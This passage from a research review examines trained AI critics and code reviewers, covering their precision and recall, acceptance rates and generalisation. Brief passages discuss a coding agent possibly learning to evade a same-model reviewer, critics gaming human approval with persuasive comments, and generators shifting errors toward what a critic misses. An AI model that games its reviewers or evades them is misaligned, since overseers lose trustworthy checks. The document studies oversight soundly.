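Changing the bonus reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas training can reduce both. Using the same search and reward model to select among ChatGPT's critiques made the selected critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision. McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT without search to a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall on naturally occurring bugs. This is better evidence for the training than a higher catch rate alone, because a critic could catch more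 bugs just by reporting more problems.

Even when the answer is sound, the search cannot return a critique without comments, because all 28 critiques quote at least one passage. At best, the critic can make a harmless remark about the passage. This did little damage on the test programs because each had a bug. If 90% of answers were sound, developers would need a rule for when to discard the critique, such as a minimum reward-model score.

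### People working with a critic

A human reviewer can also remove false claims. McAleese and colleagues had contractors write critiques starting from a draft by CriticGPT. The contractors often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own.

Critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT were much more comprehensive than those by contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those by contractors working alone. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than CriticGPT alone did at any bonus setting.

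The contractors' editing habits help explain this. Deleting comments improves precision, but contractors who rarely add any will mostly miss the errors the critic missed. The remaining hallucinated problems are probably the ones contractors couldn't recognise as false, which are also the most likely to mislead someone else.

The improvement in accuracy hardly affected overall preferences. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's own critiques. This difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. A reward based on preferences might therefore give a critic little credit for avoiding the false claims that contractors had worked to remove.

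### OpenAI's trained code reviewer

Critics used in everyday programming face the same choice on a much larger scale. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged) a day. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss somewhat more errors so that programmers would trust its comments. They argue that people will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is technically.

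The team trained the reviewer to make fewer incorrect and unimportant comments. They don't disclose the reward they used, so we can't tell from their results which of the rewards for critics works best.

When GPT-5 reviewed code with a default prompt and saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and permission to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, the trained model's comments were less likely than GPT-5's to be incorrect or unimportant.

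Programmers can still adjust the balance with written instructions, which work much like the bonus in CriticGPT's search. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Unlike CriticGPT's search, the reviewer can also leave no comments. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

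More computation can reduce false alarms too. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and the programmers had confirmed. It caught a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and additional computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. With less computation, performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. The test included only known problems, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer's new findings were correct.

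### Prompted reviewers and their filters

A general model can raise many false alarms without special training or careful prompting. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, describes giving such a model the changed lines of code and a "half-baked prompt" to find bugs. The model produced a flood of vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. OpenAI saw something similar when GPT-5 had only the changed lines.

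Cloudflare divided the work among up to seven reviewers with specialities such as security, performance and documentation, rather than training a critic. It also let the reviewers read other files. Another model then removed duplicates, judged how severe each problem was and posted a single comment. The prompts, the available information and the filtering changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change helped most.

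GitHub also combines several reviewers. It measures their work with ReviewBench, which Zhou and Carderera de Diego describe in *ReviewBench* (2026) as an open benchmark for code review agents. The benchmark contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). GitHub collected possible problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged the duplicates and assessed the remaining problems against the same criteria.

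ReviewBench reports precision and recall against this list. It also reports versions in which an AI judge decides whether findings outside the list are valid, so that a reviewer can get credit for discovering something new. Users can choose how much recall should count by setting β in the score

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Consider a cautious reviewer with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.40, and a thorough one with 0.45 and 0.70. With β = 1, their scores are 0.52 and 0.55. With β = 2, which favours recall, the thorough reviewer leads by 0.63 to 0.44, and with β = 0.5 the cautious one leads by 0.64 to 0.48. The benchmark can thus rank the same two reviewers in either order.

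GitHub reduced the share of very small changes in ReviewBench to include more substantial ones. This makes sense for measuring recall, but larger changes probably contain more problems, so precision on the benchmark may be higher than in everyday use, where many changes are tiny.

Combining reviewers helps because separate runs can find different bugs, but their false complaints also add up. A vote can remove many of these. The table shows the effect for four reviewers whose findings are independent.

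| Type of finding | One reviewer reports it | At least one of four reports it | At least two of four report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Hard bug | 20% | 59% | 18% |
| False complaint | 10% | 34% | 5% |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring two votes halves the false complaints and improves detection of easy bugs, but slightly reduces detection of hard ones. In practice, reviewers based on the same model share some mistakes, so a vote will remove fewer than half of the false complaints.

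Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports GitHub's results from combining models. On ReviewBench, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs. The best setup with only one of the models caught 61.3%, so combining them gave a modest advantage.

GitHub used ReviewBench and live experiments to design three tiers of its Copilot reviewer.

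| Tier | Reviewers | Filter | Estimated share of issues caught | Comments per review | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | Just over 1 | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another reviewer checks the findings | 61% | Just over 1 | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, using three models | Another reviewer checks and combines the findings | 67% | About 2 | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

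The additional reviewer can look for evidence outside the changed lines. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled this case, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning. Reviewers who had all overlooked that file would have voted to keep the warning.

In the Balanced tier, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three tiers. Max catches more issues, but a smaller share of its comments point to real ones, and it costs almost seven times as much as Balanced. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including those of outside users, and Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

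### Whether the author changed the code

Companies often judge a reviewer by how often programmers change their code after its comments. This acceptance rate doesn't require a list of known bugs, and it reflects the decisions of programmers who have an interest in the result. OpenAI's rate is 52.7%. GitHub compared an earlier version of Lite, which combined several runs of a model, with its previous single reviewer. Help Net Security reports that, relative to the old reviewer, the share of comments leading to a change rose by 8%, recall rose by 13.6%, and the cost per review fell by 8%. The increase in both acceptance and recall suggests that the combined reviewer was better, and didn't just comment less or more often. But an AI model judged whether a comment had caused a change, and GitHub estimated recall from how much human review was still needed.

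Acceptance rate is the share of comments that programmers act on, while precision is the share that are true, so two reviewers can match on the first and differ on the second. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, of which 60 are true. Programmers act on 45 of the true comments and mistakenly act on 8 of the false ones. Another reviewer also makes 100 comments, but only 45 are true, and programmers act on all of those and on 8 false ones. Both reviewers have an acceptance rate of 53%, but the first has a precision of 60% and the second 45%. The true comments that programmers ignore may concern minor problems, or serious ones that they intend to fix later.

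The rate at which comments lead to changes also depends on how much effort the changes take. A programmer may fix a trivial naming problem immediately but postpone fixing a serious design flaw. OpenAI's programmers often use Codex to make the changes, which reduces the effort, so a change is weaker evidence that the programmer considered the comment important.

The rules for merging code can also raise the rate. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post, describes how the team behind the coding tool Claude Code reviews its own code. Several agents search for bugs, others vote on each finding, and the system leaves out findings about style alone. Programmers can't merge their code until they have fixed every remaining finding or closed it with a reason. Some programmers will make a harmless change even when the comment is wrong,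 if that is easier than explaining why they closed it.

The way a tool groups its comments can change its acceptance rate even when it finds the same problems. Copilot combines repeated examples of the same error into one comment, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. If programmers fix an error that occurs ten times and reject one other comment, the acceptance rate is 50% with grouping and 91% without it.

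Differences between groups of programmers are also hard to interpret. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex and 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, and take this as a sign that Codex isn't learning to evade a reviewer based on the same model. The lower rate could mean that more comments on Codex's code are false, or that programmers care less about code they didn't write. Evasion would show up in the number of errors the reviewer missed, which neither rate measures.

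Asking programmers why they rejected a comment would resolve some of this uncertainty. GitHub (2026) now lets users give a reason when they close a Copilot comment, which could separate false complaints from true ones that nobody wants to fix. These reasons still wouldn't reveal false comments that programmers accepted. If developers used acceptance as a reward, a critic could learn to make its comments persuasive or easy to act on, as it can with other rewards based on human approval.

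The acceptance rate also ignores missed bugs, so a reviewer can raise it by commenting only on obvious mistakes. Anthropic's team therefore tracks incidents and how often it has to undo a merged change, to detect bugs that get through. From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%. The undo rate reflects the damage from missed bugs, but automated tests, human approval of risky changes and gradual releases also affect it, so the drop can't be attributed to the critic alone.

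## Whether critics work beyond their training data

Critics in use, such as models that review code, will face answers that are out of distribution, meaning unlike their training data. These answers may contain new kinds of error, belong to a new task or come from a new generator. If the critic helps train the generator, the generator's mistakes also change during training. A critic may handle one of these changes and fail at another, and many experiments change two at once, which makes failures hard to explain.

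### New kinds of error

CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that contractors had inserted. In tests by McAleese and colleagues, natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as expected, since an earlier rater had already caught each one. But CriticGPT without its search procedure compared more favorably with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. This fits its tendency to leave out types of error that contractors rarely inserted.

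A likely reason is that most raters could see a description of the inserted bug and favoured critiques that found it. Comments on other types of error would seldom have improved a critique's rating, so the critic learned to make fewer of them, including correct ones.

Part of the difference may come from the team using different measures. It counted how often a critique named the known bug for inserted bugs, and how often raters found the critique comprehensive for natural ones. But the search procedure, which forces the critic to keep commenting, generally improved both results. This suggests that CriticGPT could still detect some of the errors it had learned not to mention.

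A larger mismatch between training errors and real ones can do more damage. For example, after imitation training on artificial errors, Akyürek and colleagues' sorting critic made GPT-3's lists worse. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs that critics learn from, because those bugs might be more like models' natural mistakes, but they leave this to future work.

### From code to ChatGPT's other answers

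McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

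The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, so these figures don't show that critiques made reviewers four times better at finding errors. The paper doesn't report what share of answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged a quarter, the problems it found would affect 6% of all answers (0.24 × 0.25), no more than a second reader found without it. If it flagged 80%, they would affect 19%.

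The reviewers who saw a critique may also have accepted some false complaints, since these answers had no reference flaws to check the complaints against. A fairer test would take only flagged answers and show the critique to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

In the experiment, the critic found problems in kinds of answers it had not trained on, and people confirmed hundreds of them. When the team prioritised answers whose critiques scored highly with the critic's reward model, reviewers found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones. But the critic's complaint substantially changed the rating in only 24% of the flagged cases. The paper doesn't separate code from other answers, so the figure for non-code answers alone could be higher or lower.

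### New problems with known answers

Xi and colleagues tested Critique-RL, which rewards both correct verdicts and successful revisions, on two problem sets outside its training data. SVAMP contains simple word problems much like those in GSM8K, which the critic had trained on. TheoremQA requires applying theorems, and its questions also cover physics, finance and engineering. The table shows accuracy after revision, with Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic.

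| Critic | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 19.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 83.0% | 20.5% |
| Trained with CTRL's method | 85.1% | 21.1% |
| Critique-RL | 89.7% | 21.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 5.70 points on out-of-domain tasks is the average of 9.4 points on SVAMP and 2.0 on TheoremQA. Most of the gain comes from SVAMP, which resembles the training data more closely. Even TheoremQA is not a big change of task, because its questions are still mathematical and have known answers.

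The verdicts also got much worse on TheoremQA. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers, the 7B critic's verdicts were correct 89.2% of the time on MATH-500 but only 46.6% on TheoremQA. The 72B model answered 21.4% of the TheoremQA questions correctly, so a critic that rejected everything would have been right 78.6% of the time. Even if the trained critic rejected every correct answer, it must have approved at least 41% of the wrong ones.

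Xi and colleagues point out that this is still about twice the accuracy of rival critics. But the critic trained with CTRL's method was right 21.1% of the time, almost exactly the score it would have gotten by approving every answer. One possible cause is that most answers in two of the three training sets were correct, so approving when in doubt was usually right.

Accuracy after revision can hide this failure. With a 7B reasoning model as generator, Critique-RL raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 21.6% to 30.4%. A critic trained only by imitation raised it to 29.8%, although its verdicts were correct 24.4% of the time. That critic seems to have approved most answers, so its critiques can't have identified many of the generator's mistakes. Most of the gain probably came from giving the generator a second attempt.

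The paper also presents its experiment on news summaries as evidence of generalisation. The team trained a new critic on 5,000 articles and tested it on 1,000 others, so the experiment shows that the training method works for summaries but does not show whether a critic trained on mathematics can review them. The reward model used in training also scored the test summaries, which averaged 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one.

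JudgeBench was a larger change of task for CTRL's critic, which was trained only on code. Xie and colleagues gave it pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and had it choose the better answer in each pair. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the code questions. Reinforcement learning had hardly improved CTRL's verdicts even on code, so much of this ability may come from the base model. The test also measured only verdicts, not whether the critic's advice is useful outside programming.

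Gains on unfamiliar tasks can also be very small. *CriticGen* (2026) reports on a trained critic that scores answers against written criteria. On Feedback Bench, which was not in its training data, the critic's scores had a correlation of 0.756 with the reference scores, compared with 0.752 for the model it started from.

### Agents working through long tasks

An agent's transcript is harder to review than a finished answer because a step that looks wasted may be necessary exploration. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, therefore reward a critique if the agent succeeds at the task after receiving it. They stop the agent at a random step, have the critic write 16 critiques, and let the frozen agent continue once with each. The critic, called Caddie, and the agent both start from Qwen3-4B.

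The team trained one critic with agents that searched 20 supplied passages and another with agents that searched Wikipedia. The questions came from MuSiQue, where an answer depends on two to four linked facts. On new MuSiQue questions, the critics raised the agents' success rate from 21.6% to 46.9% with supplied passages and from 10.4% to 21.1% with Wikipedia.

Both critics were then tested on other tasks without further training: DeepDive, which requires searching the web, and retail and airline tasks, which simulate customer service. The agent could ask the critic for help up to three times.

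| Agent | Critic | DeepDive | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 26.95% | 44.69% | 31.25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on passages | 29.10% | 45.00% | 37.50% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on Wikipedia | 34.38% | 48.75% | 36.88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 48.83% | 50.31% | 74.38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Trained on passages | 44.53% | 59.06% | 75.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Trained on Wikipedia | 49.80% | 58.12% | 78.12% |

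The agents did better with a critic in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the larger agent on DeepDive with the passage-trained critic, whose training included no open-ended search. The Wikipedia-trained critic, whose training was more like DeepDive, did improve that agent's results there.

The test sets are small, with 64, 40 and 20 tasks respectively, and the larger agent's best gain on the airline tasks is less than one task. Agent-RRM, another team's critic, trained on a teacher model's critiques and scores, did much more harm. With this critic, the larger agent's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 74.38% to 49.38%.

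Real work can differ from benchmarks more than benchmarks differ from each other. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) tested critics that score an agent's transcript to predict whether its work will succeed, but don't write critiques. In real use, work counted as successful if programmers merged the agent's code or if the code survived later changes. Critics trained on benchmark transcripts had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on these outcomes. The AUC is the probability that a critic scores a successful transcript above an unsuccessful one, so these critics did no better than guessing, which gives 0.5. Programmers may reject code for reasons unrelated to its quality, but a critic that had learned something generally useful about agents' mistakes should still have scored above 0.5.

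### Research papers and other tasks without known answers

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, judge a review of a research paper by checking each of its points, because a review can't be rewarded for a correct answer or a passed test. A point counts as good if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold. The reward is an F1 score that combines the share of the review's points that are good with the share of good reference points that the review covers.

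Ryu and colleagues trained their critics on submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, then tested them on papers from *Nature* and related journals, code changes, legal contracts and stories. They report that reinforcement learning improved the 4-billion-parameter model on all four kinds of text. They also report that the model outperformed frontier models on ICLR papers, but it had been trained on papers of that kind.

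The gains on such different tasks suggest that training taught the critic some general habits, such as concentrating on central claims. But the critic may also have learned to write complaints that GPT-5.4 rates highly, since GPT-5.4 both judged which review points in the training data were good and graded the tests. That could raise its scores on any task that GPT-5.4 grades. The team reports that its method still worked with a different grader, which makes this explanation less likely. For stories, the test measured only how many known problems the critic found, so it could not show whether the critic also made more false complaints.

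Human experts can't fully settle such questions either. On 226 review points from seven papers, experts often disagreed about which points were good, and their labels had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. GPT-5.4's labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' labels, so the model was about as reliable as another expert.

*ActReview* (2026) gives a better estimate of how often a trained reviewer makes mistakes. Independent annotators examined 175 of its outputs on papers from 2025 and 2026 that were not in its training data. They found technical errors in 28.0% of the outputs and severe errors in 6.3%, the lowest rate of severe errors among the systems tested. In another test, the reviewer received 360 alleged weaknesses that the papers did not support. It correctly declined to respond to 78.3% of them but treated the rest as real.

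### Weak critics and strong generators

A critic used to check the most capable models may have to review answers from a model stronger than itself. Xie and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write programs and then revise them using critiques from CTRL, a 32-billion-parameter critic trained only with its own base model writing and revising the programs. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy after one revision.

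| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained base model | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

On CodeContests, CTRL worked well with GPT-4o, a generator it had not trained with. Revision made about 12% of GPT-4o's correct programs incorrect, close to the 11% for the generator used in training. Five rounds of critique raised accuracy to 25.45%.

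On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the trained critic, CTRL, than with no critic, but better still with the untrained critic. It fixed 3.93% of all programs with the untrained critic's advice and 2.14% with CTRL's. After five rounds, it still scored higher with the untrained critic, at 35.54% compared with 34.11% for CTRL. On the same benchmark, CTRL did better than the untrained critic when the generator was CTRL's own base model.

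Xie and colleagues take the GPT-4o results as evidence that weak critics can guide stronger generators. The results partly support this, since GPT-4o improved with CTRL on all three benchmarks, but they don't show that training reliably makes a weak critic better at guiding a strong generator. GPT-4o was also clearly better at programming than CTRL's base model only on CodeContests, where the base model solved 7.88%. The base model was less than two points behind on LiveCodeBench and slightly ahead on MBPP+.

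Neither difference between the critics is large. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with 112 problems, each attempted five times, so the untrained critic's lead after one revision is about two problems per run. On CodeContests, CTRL's gain over no critic is about four problems per run.

Before training CTRL, the team also compared off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes as critics and generators. The critics could see test results. The table shows the relative change in the number of CodeContests problems solved after revision.

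| Generator | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

In the three pairs where the critic was smaller than the generator, the critic improved the results once, made them worse once and changed nothing once. Xie and colleagues conclude that critics less capable than their generators typically make the results worse, but three pairs are too few to establish this, and the largest critic also hurt the smallest generator. The percentages are consistent with each generator having solved about ten problems without help, so a change of 9% may be a single problem. Still, the small critics usually failed to help, even though seeing the test results should have made their job easier.

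Xi and colleagues found only small gains when their 7B critic reviewed answers by the 72B model. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, a gain of about six problems. On TheoremQA, it rose from 21.4% to 23.5%.

Polezhaev and colleagues provide stronger evidence for weak critics. They tested their 4B critics on MuSiQue with three larger agents that were not used in the critics' training. For comparison, they also used Kimi K3, a far larger model, as a critic without special training.

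| Agent | Search | No critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Passages | 28.44% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Passages | 46.63% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | Passages | 38.56% | 30.19% | 51.00% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Wikipedia | 19.94% | 20.06% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Wikipedia | 26.69% | 21.44% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3 | Wikipedia | 20.06% | 18.75% | 26.25% |

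With supplied passages, all three agents improved by at least nine points. The small critic helped Kimi K3 on questions where Kimi K3's own critiques made it worse. With Wikipedia, only Kimi K3 improved clearly.

The 4B critic may not have been weaker than the larger models at this task, because it had trained on it and they had not. The agents also had to work within 8,192 tokens of context, which may explain why Kimi K3 did worse than a 27-billion-parameter model. A critic trained under the same limit could help by steering agents towards a quick answer, without understanding the questions any better than they do. The results show that a small critic with relevant training can help a much larger model, but they provide less evidence about whether it could find errors in reasoning that it can't follow.

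### Generators that change during training

A critic can become outdated as the generator trains, even if the task and the generator's architecture stay the same. Early in training, the generator may make crude mistakes that general advice can fix, but later it may make subtle ones that the critic has never seen. Kim and colleagues, who train a critic for writing tasks, add that the generator's ability to use feedback changes. Advice that was too difficult to follow may become useful, and advice that once helped may become redundant.

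Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduced a method called ECHO in January 2026 that trains both models together. The generator is an agent that attempts a task and receives a score. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again once with each. GRPO then updates the agent according to the new scores and the critic according to the improvement. With first score *s*ₒ and second score *s*ᵣ, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

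$$r=\ln\frac{1.1-s_o}{1.1-s_r}$$

The logarithm gives a larger reward for improving an attempt that is already good. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. GRPO removes most of this difference because it compares rewards only within a group of eight critiques of the same first attempt.

The logarithm still affects how critiques of the same attempt compare. Suppose three revised attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With a plain difference as the reward, the advantages of the last two critiques are 0.46 and 0.93. With the logarithm they are 0.18 and 1.12, so training puts more weight on the final step to a perfect score. If a task can only succeed or fail, the logarithm doesn't change the advantages.

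Li and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen critic to measure how much harm outdated feedback does. The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), scientific experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching for evidence (DeepSearch), all in simulated environments.

| Agent | Critic during training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
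| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Frozen | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Co-evolving | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Co-evolving | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

Freezing the critic lowered the 4B agent's average score by 8.3 points (the paper reports 9.25, which doesn't match the rows in its table) and the 7B agent's by 6.0. On SciWorld, both agents scored around ten points lower with a frozen critic than when trained without a critic.

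Outdated feedback may not explain all of these losses. The critic starts from the same general model as the agent, so a critic frozen from the beginning never learns to critique attempts at these tasks. Freezing a critic halfway through training would show the effect of outdated knowledge more clearly. The learning curves offer some support for the paper's explanation. On WebShop, the agent with the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later, as one would expect if the feedback had become less useful.

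Li and colleagues also checked directly whether the agent's mistakes changed during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure in early, middle and late training, and the team mapped the descriptions by similarity. The most common causes shifted in all four environments. The shift was clearest in WebShop and DeepSearch, while failures in ALFWorld and SciWorld overlapped more between phases. Yet freezing the critic did the most harm in SciWorld and the least in ALFWorld, so the size of the shift doesn't predict the harm well.

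Polezhaev and colleagues took a simpler approach: they trained the agent on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, then froze it and trained a critic for it. With the critic, the agent's success rate when given supplied passages rose from 49.7% to 63.6%. An agent that has stopped learning from its own attempts can therefore still benefit from a critic, at least if the critic trains on that agent's remaining mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how well a critic trained with the original agent would have done.

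### Changes that these experiments leave untested

In ECHO, a useful critique helps the agent earn a higher score, so training doesn't reward the agent for mistakes the critic misses. Training a generator to win a critic's approval does reward those mistakes, so the generator's errors may shift towards them. Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy fall late in training when a generator's reward came from a fixed judge. None of the experiments on changing generators measures how fast a critic would lose accuracy on a generator trained this way, or whether updating the critic would be enough to prevent the loss.

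Few tests have also combined strong generators with tasks that have no known answers. CTRL, Critique-RL and Caddie helped stronger models on tasks with checkable outcomes. PaperCritic worked on tasks that require judgement, but a model graded its reviews. To test both together, a small critic could review a much stronger model's research, and experts could check each complaint against flaws they had established beforehand.

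For errors, the largest gap is between short programs and large projects. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on short pieces of code, without multiple files or a repository to search. They did not study bugs that arise from many lines together, which may be hard to locate or to explain in a comment on one passage.
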